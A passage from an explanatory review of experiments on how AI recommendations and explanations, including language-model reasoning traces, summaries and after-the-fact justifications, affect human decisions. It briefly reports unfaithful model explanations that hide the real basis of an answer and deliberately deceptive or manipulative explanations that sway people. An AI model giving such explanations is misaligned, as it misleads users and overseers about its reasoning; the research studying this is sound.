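| **No AI** | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| **Recommendation only** | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| **Evidence only** | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| **Recommendation and evidence** | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| **Evaluative AI** | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The AI's own probabilities scored 0.178. The evaluative group had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time. This group also took about 10 seconds longer per estimate than people who had no AI or only a recommendation. Ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly.

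A test across all five groups found no significant difference in Brier scores (p = 0.154). The gap between the evaluative and recommendation-only groups is still hard to dismiss, because it is about three times its standard error, as estimated from the averages and spread of the scores. A gap of that size would normally count as significant, but this one is the widest of ten possible gaps between the groups, and the scores did not follow the bell-shaped distribution that the calculation assumes. The experiment showed no sign that evaluative AI helped, and whether evaluative AI did harm remains unclear.

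In the evaluative group, 57 of the 91 participants (63 per cent) opened the evidence for both sides in every round. The others skipped at least some of it, as Miller had feared. This could explain why the group did no better than people without AI, who scored 0.200, but not why it did worse, because skipping all the evidence left people in the same position as having no AI. The rest of the gap must come from chance, from evidence that misled people or from the way the buttons affected them.

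Afterwards, participants described how they had made their estimates. Of those without AI, 92 per cent named at least one fact about the people they had judged, compared with 51 to 66 per cent in the groups with AI. Kornowicz takes this as a sign that people may have left part of the thinking to the AI. Le and colleagues similarly found that people used the system's evidence more and their own knowledge less, but counted this in favour of their design. Whether this is good depends on whether the system's evidence is better than what people already know.

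### Why the two experiments may disagree

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single difference can explain the results.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Is the price low, medium or high? | Is the income above the median? |
| **Facts about each case** | 6 | 20 |
| **Cases per person** | 12 | 4 |
| **AI was right in** | 50% of cases | 75% of cases |
| **Form of the evidence** | Weight of evidence, in bars | SHAP values, in bars and words |
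| **Evidence at the start** | Evidence for a low price | None until people clicked |
| **Form of the recommendation** | A price, with no probability | A probability |
| **Group without AI** | No | Yes |
| **Bonus** | £2 for at least 9 right answers | Up to £6, depending on Brier score |
| **Recommendation compared with evaluative AI** | 0.290 against 0.267 | 0.173 against 0.230 |

The AI's accuracy could explain much of the disagreement. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, the rates from the house-price experiment imply almost no benefit from hiding the recommendation, and a loss if people who avoided the AI's mistakes often still answered incorrectly. The income experiment found no benefit, which is roughly what the house-price results predict.

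The form of the recommendation matters too. Kornowicz showed people a sentence such as "The AI recommends a probability of 73%", and they could copy the number straight into their answer. People who saw only the evidence had to combine up to 20 bars in their heads and turn the result into a percentage. In the house-price experiment, the recommendation gave a price, but people still had to work out how likely it was.

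Evaluative AI also has less to add when a question has only two possible answers. Any fact that supports an income above the median counts equally against an income below it, so the evidence on each option contains the same information. It closely resembles a conventional feature-based explanation with the AI's answer removed. Miller designed his framework for choices such as one between seven skin conditions, where the evidence on each option can differ. Kornowicz suggests testing questions with more options for this reason.

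The Brier scores in the last row are not comparable across the two columns, because Kornowicz scored the probability of one event, while the house-price experiment scored people's confidence in the answer they chose from three options.

### Skin cancer and language models

Anyone can try to predict house prices and incomes, but Miller had experts in mind. In the 2025 version of their paper, Le and colleagues added a study of skin-cancer diagnosis, in which people with a background in the subject tried both kinds of support.

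The hypothesis-driven screen was based on the skin-lesion tool that Le and colleagues had already built. The tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid* describes how users rated the likelihood of each of seven diagnoses with sliders, without having to look at the evidence on all of them. On the other screen, described in *Understanding the Web Interface of Recommendation-Driven Decision-Aid*, the AI named one diagnosis and gave the evidence for and against only that one. This screen is a fair rival to evaluative AI because it includes evidence against the recommendation, which Miller had said recommendation-driven systems usually leave out.

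Participants with more experience of diagnosis preferred the hypothesis-driven design. This fits Miller's argument that experts want to test their own ideas, and these participants were much closer to his intended users than online workers are. But their preference does not show that they diagnosed better with it.

Other researchers have begun to adapt the framework to language models. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues propose EADS (Evaluative AI-based Decision Support), which lets users explore all the possible outcomes of a decision instead of explaining only one.

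### Suspicious ships

Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, applied evaluative AI to evidence that arrives over time. Their 275 online participants looked at the route of a ship that might be fishing illegally, estimated which of three destinations it was heading for, and decided whether to send the coast guard. Each worked through six scenarios, and the AI was right half the time.

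The AI compares the ship's movements so far with the best route to each destination. A destination becomes less likely when the ship makes a move that would be a detour on the way there. One group saw only the most likely answer, with an explanation, and another saw the probability of every answer, also with an explanation. The hypothesis-driven group instead saw, for each answer, the movement that most supported it and the one that most counted against it.

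The researchers illustrate how the system selects those movements with a car that might be going to a supermarket, a gas station or a park. After each of the car's six moves, the cumulative weight of evidence for the supermarket is 0, 0, 0.22, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.64. The system picks the sixth move as the main evidence for the supermarket because the total is highest then. But the fifth move increased the total most, and the sixth added only about half as much. A user could therefore mistake the latest move for the strongest reason in favour of a destination when most of the evidence came earlier. The system avoids this problem for evidence against a destination by looking for the largest fall in the total.

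Each of the six scenarios had two questions, so the hypothesis-driven display can be compared with each of the other displays 12 times. The table counts the comparisons in which the hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better or worse Brier score.

| Compared with people who saw | Better | Worse | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The AI's most likely answer** | 4 | 5 | 3 |
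| **The probability of every answer** | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that their design helps in complex situations. On the question about destinations, the hypothesis-driven group did better than the group shown the most likely answer in scenarios 4, 5 and 6, and worse in scenarios 1, 2 and 3. The researchers had designed scenarios 3 to 6 to be complex, but say that people seem to have found scenario 3 fairly easy. Complexity explains little of the results on the coast guard question. The hypothesis-driven group clearly did better than both other groups in scenario 2, which was meant to be simple, and did worse than the group shown the most likely answer in scenarios 3 and 6.

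The results on destinations could have another explanation. A display that hides the AI's answer should do relatively badly when that answer is right and relatively well when it is wrong. If the AI's mistakes about destinations came mostly in the later scenarios, the same pattern would appear even if complexity had no effect.

When people judged destinations, the hypothesis-driven display reduced overreliance compared with both other displays but increased underreliance, which is the familiar trade-off. When they decided about the coast guard, the displays did not differ significantly in either kind of error.

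People given the probability of every answer took about 15 per cent longer than the hypothesis-driven group. The researchers suggest that the hypothesis-driven group may have been quick because they looked only for evidence on what they already believed, which would be the kind of fixation Miller hoped to prevent. People also rated this display as less predictable than the other two, and its explanations as less satisfying than those that came with a single answer.

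### Equal accuracy and different thresholds

By 2026 there was little evidence that hiding recommendations made people more accurate, and supporters of the idea began to look at how people reached their decisions. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Michaela Benk and Tim Miller imagine two forensic analysts who identify the same suspect, one with a recommendation and the other with only tools for exploring the evidence. They argue that the analyst with the recommendation may have accepted weaker evidence, and that measuring accuracy would not reveal this.

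Their 290 participants solved word puzzles, judging whether a certain theme was present among 16 words, some chosen to mislead. They did 10 puzzles with feedback and then 10 without. The researchers generated the AI's output in advance with GPT-4 and adjusted it to be right 70 per cent of the time. One group had no AI, and another could explore the evidence and the AI's uncertainty without a recommendation. Three groups received a recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation and one with tools for exploring other interpretations.

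The groups did not differ significantly in Brier scores or in sensitivity, which here means how well people told puzzles with the theme from puzzles without it. But people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation, a difference of more than half an hour over 100 puzzles.

The groups differed in their decision threshold for saying that the theme was present. A threshold of 0 is neutral, and a positive threshold means leaning towards "no". The second column of the table shows the thresholds, calculated by adding the differences between the groups to the baseline in the researchers' statistical model. The other columns illustrate what such thresholds would mean if sensitivity were 1 in every group and half the puzzles contained the theme, both of which are invented values.

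| Display | Threshold | Themes found | False alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 1.16 | 25% | 5% | 60% |
| **Evidence without a recommendation** | 1.07 | 28% | 6% | 61% |
| **Recommendation only** | 0.97 | 32% | 7% | 62% |
| **Recommendation and exploration** | 0.95 | 33% | 7% | 63% |
| **Recommendation and explanation** | 0.82 | 37% | 9% | 64% |

All three groups with recommendations had significantly lower thresholds than people without AI, but the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not. This does not prove that exploring the evidence and receiving a bare recommendation have different effects, since their thresholds are only 0.10 apart and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06. The group that explored the evidence differs much more clearly from the group that received an explanation.

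The group that had both a recommendation and tools for exploration fills a gap left by the house-price experiment. Its threshold was almost the same as that of people who had only a recommendation, so being able to look at alternatives did not cancel the recommendation's effect. This supports Miller's view that the recommendation itself must be removed if the aim is to leave people's standards of evidence unchanged.

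### Whether the lower threshold is a bias

People without AI were already very cautious, with a threshold of 1.16. In the illustration, they miss three quarters of the themes that are there. Recommendations moved people towards the neutral point, but even the lowest threshold, 0.82, was still well on the cautious side. Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but if missing a theme is as bad as imagining one, the recommendations made people's judgement less biased, while the hypothesis-driven display preserved the bias they already had.

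The change over time is open to the same objection. People who had a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their thresholds between the first 10 puzzles and the last 10. The researchers call the recommendation a "moving anchor" that pulls people's standards along with it. But participants had just received feedback on 10 answers, and if that feedback showed them that they had been missing themes, it was sensible to require less evidence, and the groups that did not adjust had learned less from it. However, sensitivity improved most in the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation, so that group did learn something about the puzzles.

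A person who takes good advice into account may also seem to have a lower threshold for saying "yes". Suppose someone working alone says "yes" to 15 per cent of the puzzles, and the AI recommends "yes" for half of them. If the person gives the recommendations any weight, they will say "yes" more often. This would be reasonable if the recommendations contained information the person lacked, but then sensitivity should also have risen, and it was not significantly higher with recommendations.

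Whether a threshold is too low depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the table's invented values, a threshold of 1.16 is ideal if a false alarm does about 3.2 times as much harm as a miss, and 0.82 is ideal if it does about 2.3 times as much. For the forensic analysts in the example, a false alarm is an accusation against an innocent person, which most people would consider far worse than failing to identify a suspect. A recommendation that lowers their threshold could therefore be dangerous even if overall accuracy stays the same. In cancer screening, a miss can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to another test, so the same shift could save lives.

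## Explanations written by language models, 2023 to 2026

Benk and Miller used GPT-4 to prepare the advice for their word puzzles. GPT-4 is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text. Most earlier experiments used systems that produced only a label or a number, so researchers had to build a separate display to explain it. A language model gives reasons in fluent prose with nearly every answer, whether the answer is right or wrong, and will produce reasons for the opposite answer if a user asks.

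### Traces, summaries and justifications

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, distinguish three kinds of text that people may see beside an answer:

- **A reasoning trace** is the text that some models generate before they answer. It looks like someone thinking aloud, with false starts and second checks. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 shows its traces in full.
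- **A summary of the trace** is a shorter and tidier version. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show their users summaries instead of the traces themselves.
- **A justification written afterwards** starts from the finished answer. The same model or a different one receives the answer and writes reasons for it.

None of these necessarily reflects how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it does, and plausible if it makes sense to a reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a readable, persuasive explanation can be unfaithful and give people unjustified confidence in the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasons did not mention the pattern.

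A trace is more plausibly faithful than a justification because the model generates it before the answer, so it can influence the answer. But Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached right answers after traces that made no sense to a human reader, and others in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. They also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which participants trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones when they saw only one kind of explanation.

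An unfaithful explanation may still be useful if it helps someone verify the answer, as Fok and Weld argued. Experiments can test whether it does so in practice.

### Fact-checking with arguments, passages and links

Fact-checking suits such experiments because people can compare what the model writes with other texts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Some read a language model's verdict and explanation, and others read passages that a search system had retrieved.

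Si and colleagues found that people who checked claims using a language model's explanations were about as accurate as people who used retrieved passages, and faster. But they relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. Having the model argue both that the claim was true and that it was false reduced this overreliance, but people still did no better than with the retrieved passages. Showing people the passages and the explanation together was also no better than showing them the passages alone.

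Explanations probably save time and cause overreliance for the same reason. People who get an explanation can skip reading the passages, but reading them would have exposed a mistake.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the separate effects of three features of a model's response in an experiment where 308 people answered factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

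A contradiction is a useful warning because a reader can notice it without knowing the subject. The effect of the links is harder to interpret. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), participants opened at least one link only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, so merely seeing a credible source may explain much of the effect. Kim and colleagues had also vetted the linked pages for accuracy, whereas a chatbot's own links may lead to pages that are wrong or do not support its answer.

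### Putting the evidence on the same screen

Warren and colleagues let participants read sources without following a link. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A mid-sized language model had judged each claim true or false, and it was correct on half of them. The verdict appeared beside a certainty score and two boxes, each of which opened to show a document the model had used.

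A third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The rest saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the score. The participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

In early trials without a time limit, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. Warren and colleagues therefore asked whether the verdict was usable instead of whether the claim was true, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

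Sensitivity (d') in the table is calculated from the first two columns.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d' | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
| **Of the verdict** | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| **Of the uncertainty** | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong. People in all three groups told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and much better than the participants in the used-car study. Access to the documents is a likely reason for the difference, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any.

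Because every group had the documents, the experiment cannot prove that they were responsible for the result. People who had an explanation opened fewer documents, but this did them no measurable harm here, perhaps because many still read at least one. If the documents had been harder to reach, more people might have relied on the explanation alone.

The certainty score misled people. They used 63 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 47 per cent of those with low certainty, although Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether a verdict was correct. People also looked for signs of quality in the documents, whose sources the researchers had hidden. Some took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

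### More persuasive wording, but no better decisions

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people follow an AI more closely and catch fewer of its mistakes when its explanations are more persuasive. Of the 320 participants, half predicted from census data whether someone's income was above a threshold, and half predicted whether a pupil would pass a class. GPT-4o gave them predictions, which were right about three quarters of the time for incomes and two thirds of the time for pupils.

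One group in each task saw only the prediction. The other three groups also saw a justification written by GPT-4o in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The justification appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage participants from skipping it. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The wording of the justifications made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw neutral justifications followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. The somewhat persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect, and the increase seemed to fade with the extremely persuasive style. That style included exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

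Marusich and colleagues then separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. Much of the extra agreement seemed to come from cases where it was wrong, so they suggest that the justifications made people less discerning. They had not planned this analysis, and the unchanged accuracy does not confirm their suggestion. Even if people followed an AI this accurate in 5 more cases out of 100, chosen at random, they would make only about two more correct decisions, which would be hard to detect in groups of this size.

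About 30 per cent of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw only its prediction, and 31 per cent were when they also saw a neutral justification. With the two persuasive styles, the shares were 23 and 24 per cent, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants took longest to decide with the extremely persuasive text, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared.

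The justifications in this experiment were good-faith arguments for GPT-4o's real predictions. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than accurate ones did.

### Screening proposals for a real competition

Few of these participants were doing their normal work. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran their experiment inside a real selection process. MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose, had invited proposals on health equity. The 228 evaluators screened 48 of these proposals and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject. A University of Massachusetts seminar announcement describes 72 of the evaluators as experts and the other 156 as community screeners.

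One group of evaluators worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with either kind of AI help were 19 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection.

Lane and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluators made better decisions with AI recommendations than without AI, but that adding rationales brought no further improvement. A later version judged decisions against an independent panel of experts, according to a notice from the webinar organiser TECHNIS for a talk in November 2026. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes this version as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and that recommendations with rationales did not. That difference would not by itself prove that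 the rationales did harm, but neither version found that they helped.

The later version also reports that evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to accept recommendations to reject, and so turned down more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. They made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person overrules a mistaken recommendation. Wright gives no rates for these effects, so it is hard to judge how serious they were.

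Okoone, a technology company, reports in its summary of the research, *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, that evaluators working without AI made the same decision as the unseen AI recommendation 54 per cent of the time. With AI help, agreement was about 75 per cent, whether or not evaluators saw a rationale. The rationales seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. The summary also reports that evaluators with rationales passed fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected.

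A stricter decision threshold would lead evaluators to reject more promising proposals and pass fewer weak ones. Suppose that rationales lead evaluators to reject ten more proposals, five promising and five weak. The number of correct decisions stays the same, but the competition loses five promising ideas for good, whereas later rounds could still have weeded out the weak ones. The same caution might be welcome in checks for fraud or faulty products.

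"Correct" here means agreeing with the panel. Nobody knows yet which proposals would have succeeded, and experts can also undervalue unusual ideas. Lane and colleagues worried about such ideas and saw signs that rationales made evaluators reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

### Answers that people could not check

Palod and colleagues directly compared traces, summaries and justifications, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow the vocabulary, but most could not solve the problems and had little to rely on except the text.

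Each participant saw eight problems with answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each. One group saw only the answer, and three others also saw a trace, a summary or a justification, respectively. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, in which a model gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. Unlike the evaluative AI that Le and colleagues tested, this display still showed the AI's answer and discussed no other answer.

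Palod and colleagues focus on "false trust", the share of a person's accepted answers that are wrong. Someone who accepted all eight answers would have a false trust of 50 per cent. The last two columns give sensitivity and the decision threshold, calculated from the first two.

| Participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
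| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| **Justification** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| **Summary** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| **Trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| **Two-sided** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and that traces and justifications persuaded people without informing them. Their own figures contradict this. They write that only people with the two-sided explanation both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, but people with summaries also did both, and people with traces did too, by a very small margin. False trust was also lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without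 them.

The trace and the two-sided explanation led to the same accuracy and almost the same sensitivity, but people who read traces had a lower threshold for accepting answers. People who read two-sided explanations were about as cautious as those who saw only the answer. Only the justification made people accept noticeably more wrong answers, and the increase was under four percentage points.

None of these results is statistically secure. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The largest difference in accuracy, between 53.8 and 60.4 per cent, is 6.6 points, with a standard error of about 5 even if every judgement were independent. The difference in false trust between the two-sided explanation and the bare answer is 6.4 points, with a standard error of nearly 7. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, because each person made eight judgements and four of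 the problems were the same for everyone. People who saw traces or justifications accepted about 14 more right answers per 100 than people who saw only the answer. That is roughly twice the standard error, but with this many comparisons a difference of that size can easily arise by chance.

The experiment is therefore too small to show that any kind of explanation improved discrimination, that only one kind did, or that traces are harmless.

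The better display would depend on how often the AI is right. Palod and colleagues made it wrong half the time, which favours a display that makes people cautious. If the AI were right in 90 of 100 cases and people behaved the same way, those shown traces would make about 72 correct judgements and those shown two-sided explanations about 66.

Results by level of knowledge are even less certain and do not consistently favour the two-sided explanation. Participants who thought they could solve a problem given time were most accurate with the two-sided explanation, at 64 per cent. When participants said they could not solve a problem at all, accuracy was slightly higher with a trace than with the two-sided explanation (58.9 per cent against 56.7), and false trust was slightly lower (43.9 per cent against 45.9).

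### When an unhelpful explanation is a warning

Participants also said that 83 per cent of the justifications, but only 56.5 per cent of the traces, had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The justifications scored highest even though they were the text least connected with the answer's origin, since a different model had written them after the fact.

Traces seem to have been useful partly because people sometimes found them unconvincing. People accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent of the time when they did not. Their judgements were more accurate when they found the trace unhelpful (67 per cent against 56). The published rates imply that the answer was wrong in about 56 per cent of the cases with an unhelpful trace and 45 per cent of those with a helpful one. The difference is modest, but a muddled trace may be a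 sign of an error that a polished justification would hide.

If that is right, tidying up a trace could remove something people need. Accuracy in this experiment was four points lower with summaries than with full traces, though that difference could again be due to chance. Companies may have good reasons to show summaries, since a full trace can run to several pages, but ease of reading is a poor guide to whether a summary helps people catch mistakes.

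### What prose adds to bars and highlighted words

Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues (2025) that compared an older kind of explanation, feature-based charts, with short stories a language model wrote from those charts to explain an AI's predictions. General users found the stories more convincing than the charts in 93 per cent of cases and understood the AI's reasoning much better with them. The stories did not change whether people agreed with the AI.

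This resembles the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people understood a model and still missed its mistakes. Several of the newer studies also found extra agreement with the AI, so better-written explanations have not removed a problem that researchers had already found with bars and coloured words, from the highlighted hotel reviews onwards. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study that raises the same concern about doctors.

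Readers can check the claims in a written explanation against a document or against one another. They can't do this with a bar showing that steady income counted in an applicant's favour. One participant in the study by Warren and colleagues wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." This is consistent with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which participants relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves. In both cases, readers benefit only if the error is visible in the text, and a model that writes more consistently could make the same mistakes harder to see.

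Language models have also made it easy to argue both sides of a question. For the law school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, a researcher had to write the arguments for the wrong answers by hand. A model can now write such arguments for any question in seconds, even when there is no real case to make. In an example from Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 has solved an integral correctly, and the reasons why the answer "might be incorrect" are a list of possible mistakes, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve a result. A reader who cannot do the integral cannot tell that none of these mistakes happened.

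## Whether explanation is still the right thing to work on

Many of the experiments above, including those on language models, were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis addresses this by pooling experiments. To put their results on a common scale, it divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores. An effect of 0 means no difference, and an effect of 0.5 means that the average person in one group outscores about 69 per cent of the other group.

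### What explanations add to an AI's answer

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found nine articles that reported enough detail to pool. These contained 44 experimental conditions, which the paper counts as separate studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles.

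| Comparison | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's answer and explanation, against no help** | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| **AI's answer and explanation, against the answer alone** | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The first row mostly reflects the value of having an AI at all, while the second isolates the effect of the explanation. The 0.07 could easily be chance, since it comes from 11 comparisons with 999 observations. Haag's estimate of 0.09 for the same question is statistically significant because it draws on 7,706 participants. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw an explanation would do better than about 54 per cent of those who saw only the AI's answer, compared with 50 per cent if explanations had no effect.

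Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study for flaws such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those rated as having some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was no longer significant. Both meta-analyses also measured only accuracy, so they cannot distinguish an explanation that exposes the AI's mistakes from one that persuades people to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are.

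A small average effect could hide explanations that work very well in some settings. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study might lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag's findings make hidden successes less likely. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and removing them hardly changed the average. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature-based explanations, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the facts would have changed the AI's answer.

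The two meta-analyses define "explanation" differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, while Haag counted some displays with confidence scores as having no explanation. Both still arrived at a figure close to zero.

### Who is better alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, asked the broader question of when a person and an AI achieve complementary performance. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23). Whether the AI explained its advice or stated its confidence made no significant difference, and they suggest that the field pay less attention to both. This evidence is less direct than Haag's because it mainly compares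 experiments on different tasks.

It did matter whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), which used the same interface for several tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both of these:

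| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Stubbornness could also account for part of the pattern. Berger and colleagues found that people usually keep their own answer when an AI disagrees, which does little harm if they are better at the task than the AI but a lot if they are worse. But stubbornness alone could not have raised the bird score from 81 to 90 per cent.

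In nearly all these experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and the person made the final decision, and about 85 per cent of the results came from choices among fixed options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 results and was not significantly above zero.

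In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a sequel on generative AI, which produces text or images. For this study, AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Much as before, people with generative AI did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), although only 54 experiments had tested the AI by itself.

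This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, the comparison in which mere persuasion helps most. Vaccaro and colleagues also call the finding exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from those without in other ways.

### Clinicians and a visibly flawed AI

Most participants in the pooled studies of explanations were not experts, who should be best able to notice when an AI has reasoned badly. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians an unusually easy chance to notice bad reasoning. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed written cases of hospital patients with respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia,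 heart failure or chronic lung disease. They worked on two cases alone and six with an AI, which gave explanations to about half the participants.

The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of a chest X-ray the AI had relied on. Some of the AI models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

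| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard AI** | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| **Biased AI** | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven points from a baseline of 73 per cent. Adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, which was not a significant improvement. The heatmaps pointed at the wrong part of the body, and the researchers had expected clinicians to notice. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what a heatmap means as well as what it displays. The result matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to let clinicians review the logic of their models.

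Other medical studies also find that explanations add little accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, however, dermatologists trusted the AI more and were more confident in their diagnoses when it gave explanations.

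### The same explanation for lay people and physicians

A study published in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026 compared how lay people and physicians use explanations of skin images. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the full design.

The 623 lay participants judged whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma. The AI was right on 10 of them. Every participant saw the AI's answer and confidence, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

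| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer and confidence only** | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| **Heatmap** | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| **Language-model explanation** | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations mainly made people more willing to accept advice. On these figures, a language-model explanation raises accuracy by 4.8 points over the bare answer when the AI is right and lowers it by 6.5 points when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58 per cent of the time.

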